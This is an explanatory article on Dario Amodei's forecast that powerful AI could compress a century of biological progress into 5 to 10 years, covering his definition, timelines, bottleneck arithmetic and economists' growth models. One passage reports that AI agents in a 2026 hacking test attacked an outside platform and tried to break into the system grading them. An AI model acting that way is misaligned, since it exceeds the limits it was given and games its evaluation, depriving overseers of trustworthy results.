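# Dario Amodei's forecast of a compressed twenty-first century: how powerful AI would speed up science, health, development and governance

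## What Amodei predicted and what kind of AI the prediction assumes

Dario Amodei is an American AI researcher and the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He took a physics degree at Stanford and a doctorate in biophysics at Princeton, where he studied the electrical activity of neural circuits. He then worked on cancer cells as a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford's medical school. From 2014 he worked on machine learning at Baidu, Google Brain and OpenAI, and in 2021 he founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and five other former OpenAI staff. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he moved from biology to AI because he had become convinced that AI would eventually be the most effective way to speed up biomedical research.

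In October 2024, Dario Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay on what AI could do for human welfare. He forecast that sufficiently capable AI would let biology and medicine make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. Amodei usually writes about AI's risks, and he meant the essay to describe the future that avoiding those risks would make possible. The essay defines the AI he has in mind, sets out a framework for judging how much such AI would speed things up, and then covers five areas of life. He calls his predictions guesses, admits that he had no rigorous method for his list of medical advances, and offers the essay as a starting point for a group of experts who could do it better.

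### The definition of powerful AI

Amodei avoids the common term "artificial general intelligence", which he finds imprecise and loaded with science fiction. He writes of "powerful AI" instead, and Amodei gives it six properties:

1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
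2. It can use whatever a person working at a computer can use, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet. Through these it can order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions, all with more skill than the most capable humans.
3. It works on its own. Given a task that takes hours, days or weeks, it goes away and does it as a smart employee would, and asks for clarification where necessary.
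4. It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. In theory it could design new equipment for its own use.
5. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies of it, and each copy absorbs information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The physical world, or slow software, may still hold it up.
6. The copies can work independently on unrelated tasks or together on a shared one, in the way human colleagues do, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular work.

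He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The scale shows why he chose a country rather than a university or a company. One million copies working at ten times human speed would do as much thinking in a year as ten million people, and at a hundred times human speed, as much as a hundred million. The comparison holds only for thinking, because faster thinking doesn't shorten a three-week wait for cells to grow.

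The definition matters most for the biological forecast. Amodei has in mind a "virtual biologist" that chooses experiments, runs them through robots or human assistants, and invents new methods of measurement. This is his reply to the many biologists who doubt that AI can do much for their field because they picture a tool that analyses data but cannot produce better data. Evidence about AI as a tool for analysis is therefore only part of what is needed to judge the forecast.

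Amodei also assumes that the AI is aligned, meaning that it would not break laws or harm people to complete its tasks, though he leaves this condition off the list. If the AI is not aligned, he writes, "we're back to talking about risks".

The period of 5 to 10 years begins only when AI of this kind exists. Amodei deliberately sets aside the question of when that will be, so the essay contains a conditional forecast and a separate, much more tentative guess about the arrival date. Either could be right without the other. If powerful AI arrived in 2040 and most diseases were defeated by 2050, the forecast would have succeeded and the guess would have been badly wrong. Slow medical progress in 2025 or 2026 also does not refute the forecast, since the systems of those years are at best forerunners of the AI it describes.

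### The forecast and its two rejected alternatives

Amodei places his view between two positions he considers false. One is the "Singularity", in which superior intelligence builds on itself and transforms the world within seconds or days. He objects that hardware takes time to build and biological experiments take time to run, no matter how intelligent the experimenter is. He expects AI to help create better AI, but he argued in 2024 that this would affect the rest of science less than people imagine, because factors other than intelligence would soon limit its speed.

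The opposite position is that shortages of real-world data, or social obstacles, already limit progress so tightly that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. Amodei credits the economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Matt Yglesias with raising this as a serious concern, though he doubts that either fully holds it. He replies that he can think of hundreds of scientific and social problems on which a large group of very smart people would make drastically faster progress, especially if they could act in the world as well as analyse it. He is appealing to intuition here, and the detailed argument has to come from the particular fields.

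He expects a mixture of the two that varies by task. At first, a few factors, such as the speed of experiments, would heavily limit what AI could achieve. Later, AI would find ways around many of them.

Amodei guesses that powerful AI could increase the rate of major discoveries in biology at least tenfold, delivering the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He calls this outcome the "compressed 21st century". A tenfold speed-up would mean 50 years of progress in 5 or 100 in 10, but his ranges also allow for anything from fivefold (50 years in 10) to twentyfold (100 years in 5). He is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into a single year, because some experiments must follow one another and each takes a minimum time. Yet he is open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years. In his view, these delays set a minimum time but do much less to limit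 how much many parallel projects could achieve within it.

Amodei compares progress made with AI to what human biologists would have achieved without it. Nobody can observe the latter directly, so his main claim is hard to check. He suggests looking at what the twentieth century accomplished, or asking what ten advances as large as CRISPR, the gene-editing technique, and fifty as large as CAR-T, a therapy that reprograms a patient's immune cells, would bring. His specific predictions are easier to check, and they fall into five areas.

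In biology and physical health, he expects that nearly all natural infectious disease will be reliably preventable or treatable, most cancer will be eliminated, Alzheimer's disease will be preventable, and the human lifespan will double to about 150 years. In neuroscience and mental health, he expects cures or very effective treatments for most mental illness, and better everyday mood and concentration. On economic development and poverty, he hopes that perhaps half of the health benefits will reach even the poorest countries within the same 5 to 10 years, and he describes a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow by 20% a year. On peace and governance, he wants a coalition of democracies to gain a lead in AI and use it to spread democracy, and he wants AI to make courts fairer and public services better. On work and meaning, he thinks people can live purposeful lives even when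 AI does everything better, but he expects the economy will eventually need a new way to provide for them.

### How sure Amodei is

Amodei says at the outset that he is describing a world in which "everything goes right", and at the end that he does not know whether that world is realistic. Within that scenario, his confidence in his five predictions drops steeply from one area to the next. He calls the compression of biological progress his "basic prediction" and extends it to neuroscience on the same reasoning.

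Amodei is less confident about poverty because technology responds readily to extra intelligence, whereas an economy involves corruption, weak institutions and people who may distrust a treatment that works. Within this area, he is most optimistic about distributing medicines and vaccines, for which smallpox eradication offers a precedent. He is "hopeful, though not confident" about unprecedented economic growth. The 20% figure is a goal, and he says it will not happen by default.

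On governance, Amodei sees no strong reason to think that AI will advance democracy and peace in the way he thinks it will advance health. AI can help both sides of a conflict, and autocrats can use it to improve propaganda and surveillance. He writes that the triumph of liberal democracy is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". He treats work and meaning as harder to predict, but is not necessarily more pessimistic about them.

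The decline fits his argument, since human obstacles matter more in each successive area up to governance. It also matches his expertise, since he has worked professionally in biology and neuroscience, describes himself as an informed amateur in economic development, and claims no special knowledge of politics. An economist or a political scientist might have ranked the areas differently, and obstacles may simply look larger in fields one knows from outside. But Amodei knows the obstacles in biology well, which gives his judgment of that field some weight.

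Another reason to read the essay as several forecasts is that its later sections assume the earlier hopes have been met. Amodei opens the section on governance by supposing that the hopes for health and poverty have come true, and the section on work by supposing that governance has gone well too. The complete vision needs all of them to succeed, so it can be no more probable than its least probable part. The biological forecast does not depend on the others in this way, which is one reason to assess it separately.

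### When powerful AI would arrive

In October 2024 Amodei thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026, though it could also take much longer. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on AI's dangers published on 26 January 2026, he repeated the six-part definition word for word and saw a "decent chance" that such AI would arrive within one to two years and a "very strong chance" that it would arrive within the next few. He relied on scaling laws, the observation that AI systems get predictably better as their developers add computing power and training tasks. He also pointed out that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and so speeding up work on its successors. At the World Economic Forum in Davos that same month, he told Bloomberg that "we're on the precipice" of a sharp upward turn (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’*).

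In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws held for only another year or two. The right-hand column below adds his 5 to 10 years to the earlier date in each statement. For the two 2026 statements, it also adds them to the later date.

| Date of statement | When powerful AI might arrive | When the compressed century would then be complete |
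|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | As early as 2026, possibly much later | 2031 to 2036, on the earliest arrival |
| January 2026 | Decent chance in one to two years, very strong chance in the next few | 2032 to 2038, on arrival in one to two years |
| June 2026 | Likely, if scaling laws hold for one or two more years | 2032 to 2038 |

Over these twenty months, the earliest date in the estimate moved back by about a year, from 2026 to 2027, and each time Amodei gave it, powerful AI was still about one to two years away. A sceptic will recognise the pattern from other technologies that are always predicted to arrive soon. But Amodei's wording also grew firmer, from what "could" happen to what was "likely", and a forecaster who was merely pushing back a deadline would have little reason to sound surer each time. The delay is also small compared with the uncertainty he admitted in 2024.

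In September 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years". He was now counting from the time of writing, not from the arrival of powerful AI. That gives 2031 to 2036, the same window that the 2024 essay implied on its most aggressive timeline. One sentence in an introduction, hedged with "could", is thin evidence that he had changed the forecast, but it is consistent with a belief that powerful AI was about to arrive.

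In the same essay he reported that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, 2026) reports one group's finding that by November Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as in the previous year. Amodei now wants to slow this down. Anthropic has delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, according to a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but it is a minor adjustment to an arrival estimate of one to two years. He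 also proposes coordinated limits on the whole industry, which could move the date much further.

### AI in December 2026 against the definition

No AI system in December 2026 clearly has all six properties, but some of the properties have already been achieved. AI systems already had the speed in 2024, when Amodei noted that they could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about twenty. Leading models can also use a computer much as a person does, so in principle they can run any robot or laboratory instrument that has a software interface, though much laboratory work still needs human hands. Amodei based the figure of millions of copies on the computing clusters he expected by about 2027.

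Copies of a model can work together in large groups. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Amodei describes the agents as a devoted collective whose members sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to break into the system that graded them. The agents cooperated, as his definition of powerful AI requires, but they lacked the alignment his forecast assumes.

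Intelligence "across most relevant fields" is harder to judge. AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics during 2026, and Amodei reported that by June they were writing most of the code at major AI companies. This largely meets two of his three examples, proving theorems and writing software. The third, writing an extremely good novel, has no comparable check. Biology, the field that matters most here, has no quick check either, because ideas about cells have to be tested by experiment. In November Amodei wrote that AI "is surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain", which describes a process still under way.

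The clearest shortfall is in long, independent work. In January Amodei cited a finding by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5, then a recent Anthropic model, could do about four hours' worth of human work with 50% reliability. Leading models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. That is within the definition's "hours, days, or weeks", but towards the lower end, and most managers would not consider an employee smart if they failed at half of their longer assignments. The requirement may also be harder to meet than it looks, because Amodei does not specify whether he means weeks of the model's time or weeks of human work. A model working at ten times human speed would do ten weeks of human work in one week.

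On this reading, the compressed century has not begun, though it may be close. Amodei gives no test for deciding when a system counts as powerful AI. If abilities arrive unevenly, with mathematics well ahead of laboratory biology, people could disagree by a year or more about when the period began.

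## What limits progress when intelligence is plentiful

Amodei's tenfold figure depends on how much extra thinking would speed up science. To estimate this, he borrows the economic idea of "marginal returns", the extra output from adding a little more of one input, such as labour or land, while the other inputs stay the same. His example is an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. If it has a hundred planes and sixty pilots, one more pilot puts one more plane in the air. If it has a hundred planes and two hundred pilots, one more pilot adds almost nothing, because planes are now the limiting factor.

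Amodei proposes considering the marginal return to intelligence, which is how much faster or better a task gets when someone adds more or better thinking and changes nothing else. It may be large for a mathematician stuck on a proof and close to zero for a biologist waiting for a culture to grow. Research institutions have had little reason to consider this return, because expert time was always scarce. DeBardeleben (2026) observes in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* that laboratories plan their teams and projects around that scarcity. If AI ended the scarcity, laboratories would run short of something else.

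### The five limiting factors

Amodei lists five things that could limit progress, beginning with the speed of the outside world. Experiments and hardware are slow, which is behind his objection to the Singularity, and people take time to reply. The delays add up when each experiment depends on the last, so a project such as a cancer cure may have a minimum length that more intelligence can't reduce. Niko McCarty gives typical times for biology in *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei from November 2024. The bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes at best, and human cells about once a day. Cloning a piece of DNA, which means copying it and inserting it into living cells, takes up to a week, and almost every experiment in molecular biology requires it. Intelligence can shorten many of these waits, though not eliminate them, because some of the delay comes from the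 method. Another bacterium, *Vibrio natriegens*, doubles every 9.4 minutes, and McCarty reckons that an *E. coli* growing twice as fast would save a day or two per experiment.

A lack of data also limits progress. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. He thinks biology lacks clean data more than data in general. McCarty gives the example that nobody can reliably predict whether *E. coli* will make a working protein from a given plant gene without trying it. Better reasoning can extract more from existing measurements, but with diminishing returns. DeBardeleben describes an experiment by Pal and colleagues in which an AI system built a network of scientific concepts over as many as 2,000 rounds.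 After a few hundred rounds, its new concepts were no longer getting farther from its starting point, although it kept finding links among them. A more capable system might have gone farther before it needed a new observation.

Intrinsic complexity limits prediction even where data are good. Amodei's example is the three-body problem, the motion of three objects that attract one another by gravity. Such systems are chaotic, so small errors grow exponentially. If an error grows tenfold every week, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely adds only three weeks of useful prediction. Another difficulty in predicting living things is that their parts overlap in function. McCarty reports that when scientists deleted the gene Akt1 in mice, about 40% died as newborns and the rest appeared entirely normal. Intelligence helps less with predicting such systems than with inventing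 tools to control them, such as gene editing.

Constraints from humans include laws, habits, the behaviour of governments and the duty not to harm people. Amodei's examples are nuclear power, supersonic flight and elevators, which all work but have had less impact because of regulation or misplaced fear. Research has many delays of this kind. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius et al., 2025) cites average waits of 50 to 138 days for ethics approval, and a study in which peer review took 17 weeks although each reviewer worked for only about six hours per round. According to IFP's *Preparing for Launch*, lead scientists spend almost half their time on grant paperwork. AI could write the applications and perhaps the reviews, but an aligned AI would not bypass the people entitled to decide. By June 2026 Amodei feared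 that AI would "jam or overload" the system that approves new drugs, so a flood of discoveries could lengthen the delays.

Physical laws are the only limit on the list that no amount of intelligence can loosen. Nothing travels faster than light, a stirred pudding cannot be unstirred, a chip can hold only so many transistors before it becomes unreliable, and erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. Few medical projects come near these limits, so they matter least to the forecast.

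Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, counts infrastructure and capital among the limits, since somebody must pay for telescopes, laboratories and factories. Amodei doesn't list money or equipment separately. This omission matters because a country of geniuses would need far more laboratories than now exist.

### How intelligence could get around the limits

Amodei writes that, over time, intelligence "increasingly routes around" these factors. Researchers might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, or build the instruments that collect the missing data. They might also improve the clinical trial system, or make human trials less necessary. In 2026 he added that AI simulation might soon replace some slow steps, such as testing a drug's toxicity in several animal species.

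Small versions of this already happen. Asimov Press' *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops* describes how one-step methods of cloning DNA have replaced multi-step ones over the past 15 years. In OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 devised changes that made a cloning protocol 79 times more efficient. That is impressive for a method biologists had long used, but a protocol that yields more can still take just as many days.

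McCarty points to a circular problem in the larger hopes. A "virtual cell", a simulation good enough to stand in for a real one, would let biologists run experiments on a computer, but building one requires much better data from real cells, and those data come from the slow experiments it is meant to replace. Robots might not collect the data quickly either. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory took six months to discover that a chemical leaching from a rubber gasket was spoiling one of its projects. To find the problem, a robot would have needed to notice an oily film that nobody had told it to look for.

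The outside world therefore also limits how quickly workarounds can be developed, at least at first. If better laboratory models took three years to develop, only two to seven of Amodei's five to ten years would be left to use them.

### The arithmetic of waiting

A simple formula shows how much waiting the forecast can tolerate. Computer engineers know it as Amdahl's law, and *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to work done with AI. Take a project that lasts one unit of time, of which a share *p* is thinking and the rest, 1 − *p*, is waiting. If AI does the thinking *s* times as fast, the project now lasts (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*, and so

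speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

As *s* grows, *p*/*s* shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches its upper limit of 1/(1 − *p*). For example, if half the time is spent waiting, even instant thinking would only double the pace.

| Share of time spent thinking (*p*) | Speed-up with thinking 10 times faster | Speed-up with thinking 50 times faster | Speed-up with instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
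| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 75% | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 92% | 5.8 | 10.2 | 12.5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 14.5 | 20 |

Even if thinking took no time, a project could speed up tenfold only if waiting made up no more than a tenth of its original time. If AI thinks 50 times faster than humans, which is within the range Amodei assumes, thinking must make up about 92% of the original time for a tenfold gain, and about 82% for the fivefold gain at the bottom of his forecast range.

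The formula also shows why Amodei, in a footnote, expected AI that builds better AI to matter less to the rest of science than people imagine. If a project is 90% thinking, making the AI 500 times as fast as a human instead of 50 times raises the overall speedup only from 8.5 to 9.8 times. He has since given the effect more weight, writing in June 2026 that it "may supercharge" economic growth. This doesn't contradict the footnote, because he was writing about the whole economy, where many tasks involve no slow experiments.

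Software development at Anthropic shows how speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole by much less. In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said that AI was writing 90% of the lines of code at the company. But he put the total speed-up from coding models at perhaps 15 to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier, and cited Amdahl's law as the reason to remove the remaining obstacles.

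For biology, estimates of *p* vary widely depending on what people count as thinking. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, assumes that reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project, so doing them 100 times faster saves less than 5% of the time. Hebenstreit and colleagues also count experimental design, data analysis, writing and publication. They asked eight senior biomedical researchers about projects they had led. The projects had lasted 72 months on average, and according to the researchers' answers, 73% of that time went to such "cognitive" tasks. With *p* at 73%, faster thinking could make a project at most 3.7 times faster. Even that limit is generous, because the 73% includes ethics approval and peer review, where much of the time is spent waiting for other people.

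Hebenstreit and colleagues reach a tenfold gain only by speeding up laboratory work as well as thinking. Their hypothetical project lasts 36 months: 24 of thinking, nine of laboratory work that machines could speed up, and three of biological waiting that cannot be shortened. Making the thinking 100 times faster cuts the project to 12.2 months, a gain of about three. Making the laboratory work 25 times faster too cuts it to 3.6 months, a gain of ten. The three months of waiting then make up most of the remaining time, so the result depends heavily on that assumption. With six months of unavoidable waiting instead of three, the gain would be 5.6. Seven out of eight researchers they surveyed thought the assumed speed-ups for running experiments and for generating hypotheses were too high.

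### Parallel projects and better experiments

Amdahl's law describes how soon one project finishes, but Amodei's forecast is about how much a whole field discovers. A field can advance faster by running more projects at once, even if each takes as long as before. *The Novelty Bottleneck* makes this point with Gustafson's law, under which extra capacity goes into doing more work in the same time. If each project takes two years, a hundred teams could produce ten times as many results in that time as ten teams. This is how Amodei can consider it possible that a thousand years of progress could happen in ten.

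Running more projects at once, however, requires more laboratories. If a field's instruments are already busy all day, faster thinking lengthens the queue for them without producing more results. *Scaling Science* (2026) lists the hard limits as samples, instruments, and the time that reactions and cultures take, and DeBardeleben adds that beam time on particle accelerators and observing time on telescopes are finite. Tenfold output would take roughly ten times the laboratory capacity, unless researchers learned more from each experiment.

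Amodei mentions that possibility in another footnote. AI might design better experiments and learn more from the first round, so that the second could address the key questions directly. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) similarly argues that AI can compare hypotheses with more past results than any individual could, and so improve the next experiment even where experiments limit the speed of research. In the formula, this reduces the waiting time. If a project is half waiting and AI thinks 50 times faster, halving the number of experiments raises the gain from 2.0 to 3.8. A tenfold gain would require cutting the waiting to less than a fifth of its original length.

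When AI can generate ideas easily, choosing well among them may be difficult. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question facing policymakers and science funders. DeBardeleben accepts up to a point that AI would also make selecting and checking ideas easier, since both involve reasoning, but argues that a model cannot use a measurement nobody has made. DeBardeleben also cites a test in which AI methods for ranking hypotheses remained far from reliable, though ranking should improve as models become more capable.

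### Whether the framework can be tested

Marginal returns to intelligence are hard to measure directly because intelligence has no agreed unit and nobody can add more of it to a field while holding everything else fixed. Researchers can measure narrower things, such as how long each stage of a project takes, or how much a team produces with and without AI. Impressions are unreliable. Patel reminded Amodei of a study in which experienced programmers felt more productive with AI while their output fell by about 20%. Amodei replied that the gains inside Anthropic were unmistakable, but his figure of 15 to 20% for those gains was also an estimate.

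The framework predicts that fields that can check their results by computer should speed up first, as *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) also argues, and in 2026 they did. One example is the degree–diameter problem, which is to find the largest possible network when each point has a limited number of links and any two points are only a few steps apart. DeBardeleben counted 192 new records by 7 October in a public table of the best known answers, covering 80 of its 126 entries. The older records are incomplete and the count does not prove that AI caused the surge, but its breadth is striking. The early progress in these fields supports the idea that waiting holds other fields back, but it doesn't show that AI can shorten the waiting, because someone who thought biology's delays were permanent would have predicted the same order.

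The idea that AI will find ways around the limits is the part of the framework most open to the charge of being unfalsifiable, because slow progress in medicine could always mean that AI has not yet found a way around them. Amodei says the key question is how fast this happens and in what order, but he gives no timetable for the individual constraints. The forecast can still be tested because it has a 5-to-10-year limit. Long before that limit, observers could check whether typical cell and animal experiments take less time, whether each discovery needs fewer of them, and whether laboratory capacity has multiplied. If none of these had changed much five years after powerful AI arrived, a tenfold gain by year ten would be very hard to reach.

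## Economists' models of bottlenecks and growth

Amdahl's law describes a single project, but economists apply much the same reasoning to a whole economy, where output depends on many tasks and a shortage in one can hold back the others. They call such a limiting task a weak link. In the standard example, retold on the blog Conversable Economist (2026), the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber seals brittle, and better engines would not have saved it.

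The Stanford economist Charles Jones uses this idea in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) to explain why AI might raise economic growth only slowly. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and neither electricity nor the internet changed that rate for long. People now have about 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones thinks AI could well speed up growth, but that most of the gain won't come until machines can do nearly everything.

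### How much one weak link can cost

The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of another. Below 1, the scarce input limits output, which stays finite even with an infinite supply of everything else.

Suppose AI takes over one group of tasks, whose output is *A*, while people and existing machines continue to do the rest, whose output is *B*. At an elasticity of 1/2, total output *Y* is given by

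1/*Y* = *a*/*A* + *b*/*B*

where *a* and *b* are fixed weights for the importance of each group. In a competitive economy, each group's share of total costs equals its share of the right-hand side. If AI's tasks account for a share *s* of costs, then *a*/*A* equals *s*/*Y* and *b*/*B* equals (1 − *s*)/*Y*. Now let AI supply its tasks without limit. The term *a*/*A* falls to zero and only *b*/*B* remains, so 1/*Y* falls to (1 − *s*) times its old value. Hence

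new output / old output = 1 / (1 − *s*)

This is the upper limit in Amdahl's law, with shares of cost instead of shares of time. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2%. An unlimited supply of half of all tasks would double GDP, and a tenfold gain would require an unlimited supply of 90% of tasks.

For any elasticity σ below 1, Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) raises 1/(1 − *s*) to the power σ/(1 − σ). The table shows how many times larger output would become.

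| Tasks in unlimited supply | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third of all tasks | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half of all tasks | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% of all tasks | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use half of all paid work to represent cognitive work, and put its share of GDP at roughly one third. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, so unlimited cognitive work would raise GDP by less than a fifth. At that elasticity, a tenfold gain would require AI to take over 99.5% of tasks.

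So the choice of elasticity matters a great deal. Jones and Tonetti point to studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which almost always find values below 1. One review of many such studies puts the average at 0.3, and two recent papers find values between 0.4 and 0.7. Computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% in recent years, even though computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily replace scarcer inputs, its share should have risen. But this evidence describes the whole economy, and tasks within medical research might be easier or harder to substitute for one another.

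The table also assumes that nobody changes jobs. If AI did half of all tasks for free, the people and machines that used to do them could help with the other half. If they were equally good at those tasks, the remaining tasks would receive twice the resources, and at an elasticity of 1/2 output would rise fourfold instead of twofold. A tenfold gain would then require AI to do only about 68% of tasks. Few programmers could quickly become nurses or electricians, so the actual gain probably lies between these two cases, but over a decade or more the table understates it.

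### Jones and Tonetti's estimates

Jones and Tonetti measured how fast machines had removed weak links in the past to judge how fast they might remove the remaining ones. They used official accounts for American private business from 1950 to 2023 and for agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and data on computers, motor vehicles, retail and software from 1987 to 2017. Because these accounts do not show which tasks machines had taken over, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate, decade by decade, how far firms had automated each one. They call this measurement "heroic". They also assume that firms generally automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first.

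Jones and Tonetti find that in private business, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. Productivity grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster in tasks done by machines than in tasks done by people, and the gap was above 3 points in every sector they studied. People barely improved at individual tasks. Jones and Tonetti doubt that today's graduates, without a computer, would be much better at writing essays or inverting matrices than graduates were in 1950.

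These figures account for past growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. This growth averaged 1.2% a year. Capital received about 35% of income, so a 3.6-point advantage for machines contributes about 1.3 points, and everything else contributes roughly −0.1. Jones and Tonetti estimate that at least 87% of this growth would not have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950. Machines would have kept improving, but only at tasks that no longer limited output.

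The result depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates of the rate of automation. If the true rate was half as high, machines' minimum advantage falls from 3.6 points to 0.1 in private business and becomes negative in software. Jones and Tonetti also changed their estimate of the minimum advantage, from 5 points in February 2026 to 3 in March. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, attributes around half of past growth to automation.

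To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which better machines raise output, higher output pays for more research, and research improves the machines. In their March draft, they consider a scenario in which AI continues the historical pattern of private business. Growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is just 13% above its old trend. Charles Jones presented slightly higher figures, 2.6% and 15%, at Stanford on 1 May.

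In the other scenario, which Jones calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth rises from 4.7% to 7.3% and then to 13%, which Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) dates to 2040. The March draft put growth in that year at just under 10%. The actual economy was not yet on this path in 2025. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that output growth through that year had barely changed from its 2013–2019 pace.

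What happens in the end depends on the last few tasks.

| Fate of the last human tasks | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines eventually do all of them | Growth explodes, but not for at least 75 years | Income becomes infinite by about 2060 |
| The human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | Growth rises very slowly towards 19% a year | Income becomes infinite by about 2060 |
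| People always do 3% of tasks | Growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year | Growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year |

In the model, growth accelerates until income becomes infinite and the equations break down. In reality, something outside the model, such as a shortage of energy, would limit growth before that point.

The historical pace of automation turns out to be close to a tipping point. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate formula for the strength of the feedback loop in the middle case, where the human share shrinks towards zero:

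feedback = (0.5 + 1.43 × yearly automation rate in %) / 3

Growth settles down if the result is below 1 and explodes if it is above 1. At the historical rate of 1.7% the result is just under 1, and at the computer industry's 4% it is about 2. The tipping point is 1.75%, and ChatGPT's estimates are not nearly precise enough to show which side of it the economy is on. The model is therefore more informative about the next few decades, when growth accelerates slowly in either case, than about the end of the century. In a passage that Kling (2026) quotes in *AI links, 8/21/2026*, Jones calls the essay's perspective "inherently speculative" and expects it to prove wrong in many respects.

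### Whether more researchers would mean more discoveries

Amodei's forecast concerns discovery, and economists disagree even about discovery in the past. In the model for which Paul Romer won a Nobel Prize, growth equals the number of researchers multiplied by their efficiency. America has far more researchers than it once did, yet growth hasn't risen, so on this model each researcher must be contributing less. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb reached that conclusion in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). One of their examples, which Nathan Goldschlag and Adam Ozimek describe in EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years. Keeping it up takes 18 times as much research as it did in 1971.

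In a formula that Jones and Tonetti take from this work, the growth rate of the stock of ideas is proportional to research effort divided by the cube of the stock. A permanent tenfold increase in effort would make the stock grow ten times as fast at first. Once the stock had doubled, each unit of effort would produce an eighth as much growth, so the stock would grow only 1.25 times as fast as before the increase.

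Amodei's compression would therefore need a growing amount of research. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the stock of ideas initially grows by 1% a year. To fit fifty years of that growth into five, research effort would have to start at ten times today's level and rise to about 45 times. Fitting a century into ten years would require a rise to about 200 times today's level. Millions of fast AI copies might supply that much thinking, but "effort" in this formula also includes laboratories, materials and equipment. The parameters also describe the whole economy, and biology could be easier or harder.

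Goldschlag and Ozimek acknowledge that if Bloom and colleagues are right, a country of geniuses is just what the economy needs to grow. But they also report contrary evidence from a study Goldschlag wrote with Teresa Fort and three other economists. Using more than four decades of data on American firms, the study finds that each dollar of research yields at least as many ideas as before, and that firms turn ideas into growth about as well as they used to. Firms of all kinds now grow more slowly, but for other reasons. On this account, adding researchers would produce plenty of new ideas but might not speed up the economy, which favors Amodei's forecast of discoveries more than his hopes of economic growth.

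In September 2025 the National Bureau of Economic Research held a conference at Stanford whose organisers asked participants to assume that Amodei's country of geniuses existed and work out what would follow. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe the resulting papers in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*. One, by Benjamin Jones, models AI in research and development. In Jones's model, even with unlimited intelligence, the pace of innovation depends on physical experiments, regulatory approval and people's willingness to adopt new things. It therefore matters more that AI can do many research tasks than that it is superhuman at a few.

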